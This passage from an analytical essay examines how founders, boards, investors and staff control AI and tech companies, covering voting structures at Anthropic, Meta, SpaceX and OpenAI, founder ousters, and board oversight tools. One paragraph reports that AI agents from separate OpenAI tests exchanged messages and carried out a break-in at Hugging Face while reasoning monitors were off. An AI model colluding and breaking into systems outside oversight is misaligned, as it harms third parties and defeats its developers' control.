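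Amodei would need three allies to use the Class F share himself, and his sister may be one. The co-founders are therefore a check on him that other founders with voting control don't face. But co-founders who have worked closely for years may be slow to act against one of their own, and outsiders may not hear about a disagreement until it is over.

### Meta, SpaceX and OpenAI

Zuckerberg can win a shareholder vote alone. According to Meta's 2025 proxy statement, the document sent to shareholders before the annual meeting, he held about 61% of the votes. He owned only about 13.5% of the shares, but almost all of his carried ten votes each. Of every 1,000 shares, he owned about 135, which gave him roughly 1,350 votes to everyone else's 865.

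Zuckerberg's control has no end date. It would weaken if he sold many of his shares, and he would lose his voting majority if his stake fell to around 9% of the company. Meta has warned investors that he may pass control to a successor of his choice when he dies. In 2016 the company, then called Facebook, proposed issuing shares without votes. The plan would also have ended Zuckerberg's extra votes if he stopped leading the company. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan in 2017. This protected other shareholders from the nonvoting stock, but it also means Zuckerberg can keep his extra votes if he steps down.

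Musk's position at SpaceX is similar. Before SpaceX absorbed xAI, he held roughly 42% of SpaceX's shares and 79% of the votes, according to press accounts of its regulatory filings. He and other insiders have shares with ten votes each.

The judge in the Tesla pay case had to study Musk's friendships and his habits in meetings to decide whether he controlled the company with 21.9% of its shares. At SpaceX his control is clear because he cannot be outvoted. Directors who disagreed with him about an xAI model would know that he could replace them, so they would have little reason to oppose him.

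OpenAI is different because the OpenAI Foundation chooses the directors and Altman has no special votes. A stock market listing would not have to change this. If Altman ever asked for a special class of founder shares, the Foundation's directors could normally block it using the Foundation's veto over new voting shares.

| Company | Who elects the directors | Who can dismiss the chief executive | When the special voting power ends |
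|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust elects four of seven, and the founders control the vote for the other three | The board, most of whose members the trust can replace | The founders' share lapses about 18 months after fewer than three eligible founders remain. The trust's share has no expiry date |
| Meta | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg casting most of the votes | The board, whose members Zuckerberg can replace | No fixed date. It lasts as long as Zuckerberg holds enough ten-vote shares |
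| SpaceX | Shareholders, with Musk casting most of the votes | Nobody who lacks Musk's support could make a dismissal last | It depends on how many ten-vote shares Musk keeps |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The board, whose members the Foundation can replace | Altman has no special voting power |

Of the three companies whose founders control the general vote, Anthropic is the only one where someone other than the founders can legally bring about the chief executive's dismissal. Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation are the two bodies best able to bring about a chief executive's dismissal, and neither answers to investors. The board of the nonprofit that is now the OpenAI Foundation dismissed Altman, a popular leader, in 2023, but could not make the dismissal last. It is unclear whether Anthropic's trust would do any better.

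### How dual-class companies have performed

Arrangements that separate votes from ownership are becoming normal in the technology industry. Using data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that first sold shares to the public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Among all companies that went public that year, the proportion was 41%, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

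Ritter found that dual-class technology companies listed since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. Technology companies with a single class of share trailed comparable stocks by 2.4 points. These returns make it hard to argue that founder control usually ruins a young technology company for its shareholders.

But the figures do not show that founder control caused the better returns. Investors compete to buy into the most promising companies, so their founders can insist on keeping their votes, while founders of weaker businesses have to accept what investors offer. The dual-class group would then do better even if extra votes made no difference to how anyone ran a company.

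Investors' returns also depend on the price they pay at the start. Suppose a share would be worth $100 with normal voting rights, but buyers pay only $90 because they fear what the founder might do. If the founder turns out to be average and the share reaches $100, the buyers make 11%. That return would come from their having worried too much, so we couldn't use it to judge whether the founder's control was useful.

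A few enormous successes can also raise an average even when many companies disappoint, and three years is a short time to judge a founder who may keep control for forty. More importantly for AI, a share price mostly leaves out harm to people who don't own shares. A company that makes its investors rich by releasing models that are dangerous to everyone else will count as a success in Ritter's data until the harm affects the company itself.

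### The founder's vision and the risk of permanent control

The legal scholars Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani offer a better argument for founder control than past returns. In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), they argue that founders value control because it lets them carry out ideas that investors don't yet believe in. One of their examples is Henry Ford, who fell out with the backers of his early car companies. A founder may know that a plan is good without being able to prove it, and investors who can't tell a slow success from a failure may stop the plan too soon.

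If the founder's plan works, all shareholders gain in proportion to what they own. Goshen and Hamdani distinguish this gain from the selfish benefits of control, such as overpaying oneself, which come at other shareholders' expense. Investors may sensibly accept some risk of selfish behaviour for a chance to share in the founder's vision, and lawmakers should let them do so.

An AI company's founders can make a similar case for caution. Delaying a model for safety reasons costs money now, and any disaster it prevents will never appear in the accounts. Investors who see only the lost sales might replace a careful chief executive with an impatient one. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic tells investors its public purpose may lead it to delay or give up opportunities, and that its structure could obstruct an unwanted merger or an attempt to remove directors. Founders with 50.1% of the general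 vote can outvote shareholders who object to those decisions.

The analogy is imperfect, though, because Goshen and Hamdani are mainly concerned with visions that will eventually make shareholders richer. In those cases, founders and investors want the same thing and disagree only about how to get it. But a safety measure that protects the public may never pay off for shareholders. Founders who use their votes to impose one are asking investors to accept a loss, which is easier to defend if the investors knew this could happen when they bought their shares, as Anthropic's did.

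Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), accept that founder control may be worthwhile when a company first lists, but object to letting it continue indefinitely. A founder who was the best person to lead a company at 30 may be a poor choice at 60, especially in an industry that changes quickly. Founders also tend to sell shares over time, so they bear less of the cost of their mistakes.

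They are also unlikely to give up control voluntarily. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion under its founder and would be worth $110 billion under somebody else. A founder who owns 20% would gain $2 billion by stepping aside, but one who owns 2% would gain only $200 million. If being in charge is worth $1 billion to each of them, the first will leave and the second will stay, although every other shareholder would gain if the second left too.

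Bebchuk and Kastiel propose a sunset clause, which ends a founder's extra votes after a fixed period, such as ten years, unless shareholders independent of the founder vote to extend them. The fixed period gives founders enough time to pursue an unusual plan and show results. Meta has no such clause. Anthropic's rule depends on how many founders remain, so their control could last for decades if they stay healthy and on good terms.

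Anthropic's founders are easier to check than Zuckerberg. No single founder controls the vote, and the trust can replace most of the board. If one of the Amodeis became unfit to lead, the other founders and the trustees could act without that person's consent. Meta's directors have no one to back them in a serious disagreement with Zuckerberg, because he controls the vote. Anthropic's founders look worse than he does only when judged by the standard of Bebchuk and Kastiel's example, because they own less of their company and plan to give most of that away.

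A sunset clause would be harder to design for an AI company than for an ordinary one. The independent shareholders voting on whether to extend the founders' control would be the same investors whose impatience that control was supposed to resist. They might end it because the founders had been reckless, but they might also end it because the founders' caution had been expensive. Giving the vote to financially disinterested trustees would keep the expense of caution from deciding the outcome, but it would work only if the trustees were independent of the founders and knew enough to judge them.

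## Stakeholder alignment, and founders who lost their support

Travis Kalanick at Uber and Adam Neumann at WeWork both had shares with extra votes, but resigned as chief executive although they could have used those votes to resist. Altman had no such shares at OpenAI and got his job back. Votes alone can't explain these results, so we also have to ask what the directors, investors and employees wanted in each case.

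Stakeholder alignment means agreement among a company's board, investors and employees. Whether it restrains a leader depends on what they agree about.

### Agreement about a person and agreement about rules

Directors, investors and staff may all agree that a founder should stay as leader. Their support protects her and may be deserved, but it leaves nobody in a good position to correct her if she is wrong. Suppose she wants to release a model early, and everyone thinks nobody else could run the company. A director who doubts the release will find no allies among the investors or engineers.

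When directors, investors and employees agree that a founder-CEO should go, the directors can dismiss her knowing that investors will keep funding the company and staff will work for her successor. A founder who knows that some action would turn all of them against her has a reason to avoid it. But they usually agree only after she has done something bad enough to lose everyone's trust.

Stakeholders may also agree on limits that bind whoever is chief executive. For example, a safety committee whose members the chief executive can't remove might have to approve each model before it goes on sale. People who admire the founder can support this rule because it doesn't accuse her of anything and will bind her successor too. But it constrains her only if they would enforce it against her. It won't if staff would rather she got her way and would threaten to resign unless the board waived it.

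Personal targets are a weaker substitute for such limits. Before the 2023 dismissal, Toner suggested that the board set Altman specific goals and review them after 12 months, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article based on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Sutskever thought Altman would meet the goals but the management problems would remain. The goals would also have lapsed when Altman left, whereas a rule that safety staff report directly to the board would still apply to the next chief executive.

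People can share a financial interest without agreeing about the leader. Two investors with identical shares both want the price to rise, but one may think the founder will raise it while the other thinks she is holding it down. Kalanick owned about 10% of Uber, so he and its investors all stood to gain from its success, but one of them still sued him.

Sharing a mission doesn't guarantee agreement either. In 2019 Altman and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, both supported using a huge supply of Microsoft's chips to train GPT-3, but they came to disagree about how soon to release such models. 中国企业家杂志 reports that Amodei and several colleagues separately told the board they had doubts about Altman. They left at the end of 2020 to found Anthropic, and about a third of the team that had scaled up GPT-3 left in that wave.

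### Kalanick, Neumann and Mostaque

*Ousted*, an article by Aran and Pollman in *Theoretical Inquiries in Law*, argues that scholars have paid too little attention to founders who resign under pressure despite having strong voting power. Kalanick is one of its main examples.

Employees and the public turned against Kalanick before his investors acted. Staff protested about a hostile work environment, and the public learned that Uber had used a program called Greyball to evade law enforcement investigations. In June 2017 a group of investors with 40% of the voting power pressed him to resign. Aran and Pollman write that Kalanick held most of the voting power and could name additional directors, so the investors had to persuade him. He was on leave at the time, grieving for his mother. A long fight could have seriously damaged a company in which he still had a large stake.

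More than 1,000 Uber employees petitioned for Kalanick's return, according to press reports at the time, but he did not get his job back. Later that year the investment firm Benchmark sued to remove him from the board too, claiming that he had hidden misconduct from the firm before it let him fill three new board seats. The settlement was tied to an investment by the Japanese firm SoftBank. Kalanick sold almost a third of his stake, and Uber enlarged its board from 11 directors to 17, which reduced his influence. He left the board in December 2019.

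At WeWork, which rented out office space, investors were the first to withdraw their support. The company planned to list its shares in 2019, but critics attacked its proposed valuation, its business model and Neumann's control. WeWork shelved the listing and had to find money elsewhere. Its largest investor, SoftBank, could provide that money, which gave it leverage over Neumann even though he had a majority of the votes.

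According to Aran and Pollman, JPMorgan and other big banks had also lent Neumann hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly secured on his WeWork shares. If a founder borrows $300 million against shares worth $1 billion and the shares fall to $250 million, the bank can demand more collateral or partial repayment. If she can't provide it, the bank may sell her shares, pushing the price down further. She then needs the company to recover quickly, even if that requires someone else to run it.

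SoftBank agreed to buy most of Neumann's shares, pay him consulting fees and lend him $500 million to repay his credit line. His votes didn't save his job, but they let him negotiate a high price for leaving. WeWork's staff seem to have had little influence on the outcome.

John Foley, a co-founder of the exercise-bike company Peloton, was under similar pressure when he resigned in 2022. He and two co-founders held about 58% of the votes. But he had used about a fifth of his shares as collateral for personal loans. Those shares, once worth over $300 million, had lost around nine-tenths of their value. The activist hedge fund Blackwells Capital campaigned for his removal. Foley denied that his loans were the main reason he left.

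Emad Mostaque's departure from Stability AI, which released the image generator Stable Diffusion, is the case closest to that of a frontier developer. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that Coatue, one of the company's investors, had urged him to resign. In March 2024, news broke that several of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion were leaving, and within days Mostaque resigned as chief executive and director. He said that he still had a majority of the votes and was leaving to work on decentralised AI.

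Stability AI was short of money, so an investor who refused to put in more had leverage. Researchers also had leverage because rivals wanted to hire them. Outsiders can't tell how much this pressure mattered compared with the reason Mostaque gave. But even an AI company whose founder controls the vote needs cash and researchers, and voting control doesn't let the founder force investors to provide money or researchers to stay.

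### When pressure fails to move a founder

The forces that Aran and Pollman identify are poor finances, legal trouble, anger among employees or the public, and a founder's personal circumstances. Several of these often occur together. At Pinterest, the share price fell 76% and employees walked out over alleged discrimination before the co-founder Ben Silbermann stepped down as chief executive in 2022. Before Pinterest listed its shares, scholars had warned that its founders could keep their jobs even if they became bad leaders.

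But Aran and Pollman don't claim that these forces always work. Meta's shares fell by more than half at one point while Zuckerberg was spending heavily on virtual worlds, but he remained CEO. They think Meta's vast cash reserves help explain this, because he did not have to ask anyone for money. Investors in an AI company that spends more than it earns have leverage over the founder, but they may lose that leverage once the company makes a profit. The founder could therefore become hardest to remove just when the company's models are most powerful.

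A founder may also leave too late. Elizabeth Holmes controlled the blood-testing company Theranos through shares with 100 votes each, and both the company and her career collapsed. Other founders resign but keep much of their influence by staying on as chair or keeping their votes. Some return, as Steve Jobs did at Apple.

Aran and Pollman use these findings to explain why investors accept founders' extra votes. An investor who puts $100 into each of ten companies can lose at most $100 on any of them, while one great success may return thousands. The bet looks even better if the worst founders tend to resign under pressure. This makes sense for investors, but the public's losses from a dangerous AI model have no such limit.

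### Jensen Huang's eleven days away from Nvidia

Nvidia sells chips to AI companies and doesn't compete with OpenAI or Anthropic to build the most advanced models. But its co-founder Jensen Huang, who had led it for 33 years, seemed at least as hard to replace as any of their leaders. He resigned on November 12, 2026, and returned on November 23.

Huang owned about 3.6% of the company, according to Alper (2026) in *Nvidia board meets to decide CEO Huang’s future, source says*, so he could not outvote the other shareholders. Under Nvidia's bylaws, a majority of its 11 directors could dismiss him as chief executive without giving a reason, but only shareholders could remove him from the board, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia board meets on Jensen Huang future as shares fall*.

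Huang had other protection. Around 60 executives reported directly to him, he had no obvious successor, and many of the directors were long-time investors, business partners or friends. On the day Huang resigned, thezvi wrote that Huang had deliberately tried to make himself unfireable. Having so many direct reports doesn't prove that he intended this, but it did make him harder to replace.

In late October, news outlets reported that Huang had close ties to a businesswoman whom American intelligence suspected of working for China. Beijing has denied this, and the Justice Department had not publicly concluded that she was a spy. The Straits Times' *Inside Jensen Huang’s last hours as Nvidia CEO* says that the directors were at first reluctant to act. After a newspaper described the relationship as romantic, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, confronted Huang, who confirmed it. Most directors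 still didn't want to take a public position, and Teter told them they had to.

On November 8 the board announced an investigation but expressed confidence in Huang, who admitted to staff that he had been unfaithful to his wife. Three days later The New York Times reported another relationship, with an executive who worked under him. The directors met to consider his future, and he resigned the next day. Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive. According to National Herald's *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang resigns, CFO Colette Kress named interim CEO*, the company's announcement gave no reason for his resignation.

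The company's lawyer pushed the directors, who then stopped supporting Huang. It is less clear what investors wanted at that point. Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in the days after the board announced its investigation, but shareholders may have been selling because of the scandal or because they feared losing Huang.

An internal post asking the board to consider staff opinion drew more than 1,600 comments, most of which reportedly asked for Huang's return. Tiền Phong's *Làn sóng nhân viên ủng hộ ông Jensen Huang quay lại* rightly cautions that these comments were neither signatures on a petition nor a survey of the whole company. At least one engineer announced he was leaving. According to Business Today's *‘I have not felt heard’*, he said Huang should not be above scrutiny, but that nobody had given staff an adequate explanation. A public petition gathered over 170,000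 signatures, including Elon Musk's.

The board's chair, Harvey Jones, told investors on November 17 that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". Six days later the directors voted unanimously to reinstate him. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares were up about 34% at midday. The rise is strong evidence that investors had wanted him back, though some of it may reflect relief that the uncertainty was over.

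Nvidia said its directors were satisfied with Huang's candour and had received input from "senior levels of the United States government". President Trump, who had lobbied for Huang, said he had convinced the board. Trump's government decides which chips Nvidia may export, though he was neither a director nor an investor acting through the board. Agreement among directors, investors and staff therefore leaves out people who may have more leverage than any of them.

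Wealth may not help an AI company's board hold out against pressure for long. Nvidia's directors held out for less than two weeks, even though the company had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. Nvidia was in little danger of running out of money, but its directors faced an angry industry, a falling share price and the president.

The directors introduced some limits. They set up a committee of independent directors to oversee national security and export controls, and the investigation into Huang continued after his return. Nvidia also announced a new chief compliance officer, who it said on November 23 would report to a board committee. By November 30 the company was saying the officer would report to both the chief executive and the board, according to IBTimes UK's *'Does Not Intend to Reinstate'* (2026). A new chief security officer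 will report to Huang.

Directors who learn about a problem mainly from people Huang manages will find it hard to check him. The new committee can use outside experts, which could give directors another source of information. IBTimes UK relays a Semafor report that directors have discussed expanding the board or replacing some of its members, which Nvidia hasn't confirmed. If the directors who were most willing to let Huang go are the ones who leave, the board will be less inclined to enforce the limits.

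### Comparing the five founders

| Founder | Directors | Investors | Staff | Votes held | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, 2023 | Four of six against | For | Nearly all signed a letter for him | One board vote and no significant shares | Returned after five days |
| Travis Kalanick, Uber, 2017 | Never voted to dismiss him | A group with 40% of the votes against | Divided | Reportedly a majority | Resigned and did not return |
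| Adam Neumann, WeWork, 2019 | Some pressed him to go | Largest investor against | Little influence | A majority | Resigned and agreed to sell most of his shares |
| Emad Mostaque, Stability AI, 2024 | No public vote against him | At least one urged him to resign | Several leading researchers left | A majority, by his account | Resigned and did not return |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia, 2026 | Accepted his resignation, then reinstated him | Mostly for, judging by the share price | Many for, but nobody surveyed them | About 3.6% of the shares | Returned after eleven days |

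None of these departures required directors, investors and staff to agree that the founder should go. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, and Nvidia's directors accepted Huang's resignation, without the support of investors or staff, but both men came back. The three who stayed out had all lost the support of important investors, so in this small group investors' opposition is the best guide to whether a departure lasted. Opposition from staff seems to have mattered less, since many of Uber's employees wanted Kalanick back.

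The five cases in the table don't show whether agreement among directors, investors and staff is enough to remove a founder, because no founder stayed and fought after all three groups had clearly turned against him. Agreement alone can't legally remove a founder who has a majority of the votes and refuses to leave. It would force him out only if he needed something the others could withhold, such as money or their labour.

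The founders who had voting control are the ones who did not return, but this doesn't mean that extra votes make a founder weaker, because their companies were also in trouble. OpenAI and Nvidia were thriving when their leaders left, while WeWork and Stability AI needed money and Uber faced a series of scandals. Investors want to keep the leader of a thriving company and replace the leader of a troubled one, however many votes that person has. To separate the effect of votes from the effect of the company's condition, we would need a founder with few votes who ran a failing company, and a founder with a majority whose directors turned on him while the company was thriving.

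### Founders missing from the table

These five departures are famous partly because they were dramatic. The press rarely reports on founders who quietly agree to become chair, and never on boards that want a new chief executive but don't dare to act.

Leaving these cases out could badly distort our picture. Suppose 100 boards want to replace their founders. Sixty do nothing, 30 persuade the founder to leave quietly, and 10 have a public fight. Founders win five of those fights, so someone who reads only the newspapers will think founders win half the time. But founders survive only five of the 40 attempts to remove them, or 12.5%, and they keep their jobs at 65 of the 100 companies. Someone could therefore use the same companies to argue that boards usually win or that they usually lose.

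The table also omits employees who gave up on a leader and left before any vote. Amodei and his colleagues had doubts about Altman in 2020 and left, so they were not among the staff Microsoft offered to hire in 2023. When critics leave, the remaining staff are more likely to support the leader, and the company looks more united than it would if everyone had stayed.

In ordinary start-ups, success can put a founder's job as CEO at risk. *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* (Wasserman, 2003) studied 202 internet companies and found that founders were more likely to lose that job after the company finished developing its product and after each new round of outside funding. The risk rises because a growing company needs different skills and its new investors gain power over the board.

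In *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008), Wasserman studied 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. Half of the founders were no longer chief executive by the time their companies were three years old, and fewer than a quarter led their companies to a stock market listing. So replacing a founder was common, at least where investors had the power to insist on it.

Founders have since negotiated better terms. Aran and Pollman note that dual-class companies made up 3% of American listings in 2004, when Google went public, and that dual-class companies controlled by a founder made up 19% in 2017–2019. Wasserman's figures may therefore overstate how easily investors could replace the founder of a sought-after AI company today.

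In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (2018), Michael Ewens and Matt Marx studied whether replacing a founder helps American companies backed by venture capital. In a simple comparison, companies that replaced a founder did worse than others. But this doesn't show that replacement harmed them, because investors are more likely to replace the founders of companies that are already struggling.

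Ewens and Marx avoided this problem by using changes in 14 states' laws on non-compete agreements, which stop people from leaving to work for a rival. When a state makes these agreements harder to enforce, a start-up can hire an experienced executive more easily, whether or not its founder is doing badly. Founder replacements that resulted from these legal changes improved companies' performance on average.

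This is some of the best evidence against the idea that founders are usually irreplaceable. It is less useful for judging a founder whom hundreds of researchers would follow to a competitor, because most start-ups in the data had no such leader. Like Ritter's figures on dual-class companies, it also leaves out harm to people who don't own shares.

### Directors who don't answer to investors

In the five cases, departures lasted only where important investors had turned against the founder. In their 2026 paper on what they call Ben & Jerry's risk, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School argue that directors who don't answer to investors are dangerous because they can overreach and damage both the company and the mission they are meant to protect.

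Fried and Reiter's main example is Ben & Jerry's, where Unilever bypassed the independent directors' decision to stop sales through an Israeli licensee. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, and the directors didn't get what they wanted. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", according to Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026). They think OpenAI's directors repeated the pattern in 2023. The board put investors' money at risk by dismissing Altman. Most of the directors and several prominent safety researchers left afterwards, leaving fewer people at OpenAI who were likely to insist on caution.

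Fried and Reiter see less danger to investors at Anthropic because its structure included a "kill switch" that let a large majority of investors remove the mission's guardians. They accept that this could also make the guardians less effective at protecting safety. Their paper predates Anthropic's listing. Mowshowitz has since read the company's prospectus as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust.

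Supporters of these structures reply that advanced AI could endanger society in ways that ordinary corporate governance was not designed to handle. This is a good reason to put someone other than investors in charge of safety, but it doesn't answer the charge that insulated directors tend to fail. A better reply is that directors who answer to investors can fail in much the same way. Nvidia's shareholders elect its board, yet the board ruled out Huang's return and then reversed itself within a week. Nvidia's shares had fallen sharply in the meantime, so the board's accountability to shareholders didn't protect them from the upheaval.

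Unilever and Ben & Jerry's independent directors kept their disagreements largely private for about two decades before they fell out in public, so that case is also less damning than it looks. OpenAI's directors made serious mistakes in 2023 when they gave no clear explanation for firing Sam Altman and warned Microsoft only at the last moment. Their independence didn't require either mistake, because directors who don't answer to investors can still tell them what they are doing and why.

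Fried and Reiter are right that independence doesn't give directors the power to carry out a decision that everyone else will resist. But letting investors remove directors would work worst when investors had the most to gain from a risky release. Directors whom investors can't remove would do better to get investors and staff to accept a testing rule before anyone knows which model it will delay or which chief executive will want to break it.

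## What a board can do

A testing rule is useful only if directors can find out whether the company has followed it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a board can gain real authority without any new legal right by understanding more of the company's decisions. If it understands 50% of them instead of 20%, the share effectively decided by a chief executive who understands 90% falls from 72% to 45%.

A board needs more than knowledge to stand up to a popular leader. The argument that such a leader can resist the board depends on three assumptions: the company can't run without its current staff, staff and investors will side with the leader, and directors will expect to lose. Directors can make these assumptions less likely to hold, but they have to do most of the work before a crisis.

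### Information that doesn't pass through the chief executive

A chief executive usually decides what goes into the board's papers. A board can get information independently by requiring the heads of safety, security and legal to report directly to a committee of directors, and by letting that committee question any employee in private. Altman, for example, allegedly claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip a safety review. A director with the right to phone those lawyers could have checked the claim in an afternoon.

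Evidence of this kind weakens the assumption that staff will side with the leader, because some of them only want proof. But a right to information can be narrower than it looks. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General lets Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, attend every meeting of the commercial company's board. He also receives the information that board regularly gets, plus anything else it gets about safety. This right doesn't cover information that managers withhold from the commercial board.

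Directors also need someone to check the systems that are supposed to produce their information, because managers sometimes don't know what is happening either. According to Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI noticed as early as May, before the break-in at Hugging Face, that AI agents from separate tests were exchanging messages, but didn't understand what this meant. The automated monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on those tests, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models had carried out the break-in.

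Outside assessors can do some of this checking. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine the company's models and safeguards from inside. Apollo will send six people for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

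thezvi welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise in September to give assessors the same access as employees. The safety committee could make the assessors more useful by insisting on seeing each report before managers ask for any cuts.

### Independent directors, private meetings and outside advice

A director who owes the founder nothing is more likely to test whether support for the founder is as firm as it looks, so it is less safe to assume that directors will give up because they expect to lose. But an independent director can still know too little, or admire the founder as much as everyone else does.

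Business ties can also make directors less independent. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both of OpenAI's boards in July 2026, and Not For Private Gain points out that each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. This gives them a reason to stay on good terms with Altman, though it doesn't show that they would favour him. The agreement with California requires a majority of the commercial board to be independent, but lets that board judge who qualifies.

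Directors should also meet regularly without the chief executive or other managers. In 2023 Altman allegedly gave OpenAI's directors false accounts of one another's views. Directors who often talk among themselves are harder to mislead in this way. Private meetings also help when several directors have the same doubt and each thinks nobody else does. A director who will voice a doubt only after two others have may stay silent for years if the board never meets alone.

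Nasdaq requires the independent directors of listed companies to meet regularly on their own, so holding such a meeting need not alarm anyone. These meetings achieve little if the directors know only what managers have told them, and they can backfire if someone reports the conversation to the chief executive.

A board's own lawyers and technical advisers can help it judge whether dismissing the chief executive would ruin the company. The lawyers can find out which contracts a dismissal would affect, and the technical advisers can estimate how many researchers the company couldn't replace. A company's general counsel may also give honest advice, as Nvidia's did when he pressed the directors to act over Huang, but working with the chief executive every day may make that harder. Outside advisers are less useful if they hope for more work from management or can't see the company's systems.

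OpenAI's commercial company must give the OpenAI Foundation the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board has the final say if the two disagree. But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and couldn't tell whether its board had its own lawyers. The safety committee's members all work part-time.

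Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the commercial company, testified in 2026 that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". The Foundation doesn't need to do its own safety research, but it can hardly check the company's work without people to do it.

### A successor and a written record

Naming a successor in advance weakens the assumption that the company can't run without its leader, and gives staff somebody else to support. Every board needs an emergency successor in case the chief executive falls ill, so it can prepare one without appearing to plan a dismissal.

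A succession plan fails if the successor would stand in for a sick chief executive but won't replace a dismissed one. Murati in effect refused to replace Altman when she tried to bring him back. A chief executive may also see a capable deputy as a threat and push them out. Choosing a director as successor can avoid this, but then the director stands to gain from the dismissal. Some OpenAI shareholders have suggested Taylor as a successor to Altman, which would make it awkward for Taylor to lead a case against him.

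An interim successor may not be enough to prevent the old leader's return. Nvidia had one throughout Huang's absence and still took him back. Researchers would have less reason to wait for the old leader if the board appointed a permanent successor they already respect.

Directors should also write down what the chief executive tells them and when. Dated notes showing that the chief executive gave contradictory accounts are better evidence of dishonesty than a file put together by critics who already want a dismissal. A record may also persuade staff who would otherwise side with the chief executive for lack of information, but only if directors can show it to them without exposing the people who helped the board. The board should therefore keep a confidential record and prepare a shorter version based on events it can discuss openly.

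### OpenAI's boards since October 2025

The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove the commercial company's directors as long as it holds a special class of shares, which only its own board can decide to give up. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a change in the company's mission. It must also notify him of any material change to the safety committee's authority, but it doesn't need his permission.

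Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the commercial company must be available four times a year. A director who thinks the company is ignoring its commitments can therefore tell an outside official.

However, the two boards have mostly the same members. Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation* lists the Foundation's eight directors as of October 2025, all of whom except Kolter also sat on the commercial board. Vélez and Vince have since joined both boards, and Paul Christiano has joined only the Foundation's. If nobody has left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the commercial board.

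If the Foundation decides by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano would need four of those nine to vote with them to replace the commercial board. Most of the people they would have to persuade would be voting on their own seats or those of close colleagues. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

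One advantage of the overlap is that the Foundation's directors know the business well. They can also dismiss Altman themselves when they meet as the commercial board. But the Foundation's right to remove directors is meant for when the commercial board has failed, and most of the Foundation's directors would then have failed too.

Within a year of OpenAI's restructuring, at least two OpenAI Foundation directors, including the safety committee's chair, had to be off the commercial board. Delaware's attorney general set this condition (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025), and Christiano's appointment to the Foundation's board on September 9, 2026 met it about seven weeks before the deadline. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the Foundation announced that he would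 be only a non-voting observer on the commercial one.

Christiano also joined the safety committee, and he can judge technical claims that most directors would have to take on trust. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making AI systems behave as people intend, and later became an adviser to the US government centre that tests advanced models. While he holds that job, he will not take part in any of the centre's model evaluations or in its work on OpenAI.

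In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but stressed that these numbers were subjective. If he said a model wasn't ready, OpenAI's researchers could not easily dismiss him as someone who didn't understand their work.

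Some people in AI safety think Christiano shouldn't have joined OpenAI's nonprofit board. In a comment on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, one critic wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, "to behave in low-integrity ways." Christiano's statement is some evidence against this, because he criticised OpenAI publicly on the day he joined its board. He will find that harder after two years of working with colleagues he likes.

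### Who has to act to stop a release

Altman or someone he designates still makes the first decision on a release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for dangerous models, allows leadership to reject safeguards recommended by the internal Safety Advisory Group. The board's safety committee oversees these decisions.

The agreement with California goes further by promising the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Suppose Altman approves a model for release on Thursday, and a committee of four splits evenly. If the committee can only halt a release, the model goes out because no majority voted to stop it, but if the release needs the committee's approval, it has to wait. The same is true if the members haven't finished reading the test results by Thursday.

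It isn't clear which of these rules applies at OpenAI. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI hasn't published the contract that was supposed to create the approval right, or explained which decisions it covers. The *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, and doesn't mention the power to halt a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. But Kolter testified about delays before the committee's "final review" of a model, which sounds more like approval.

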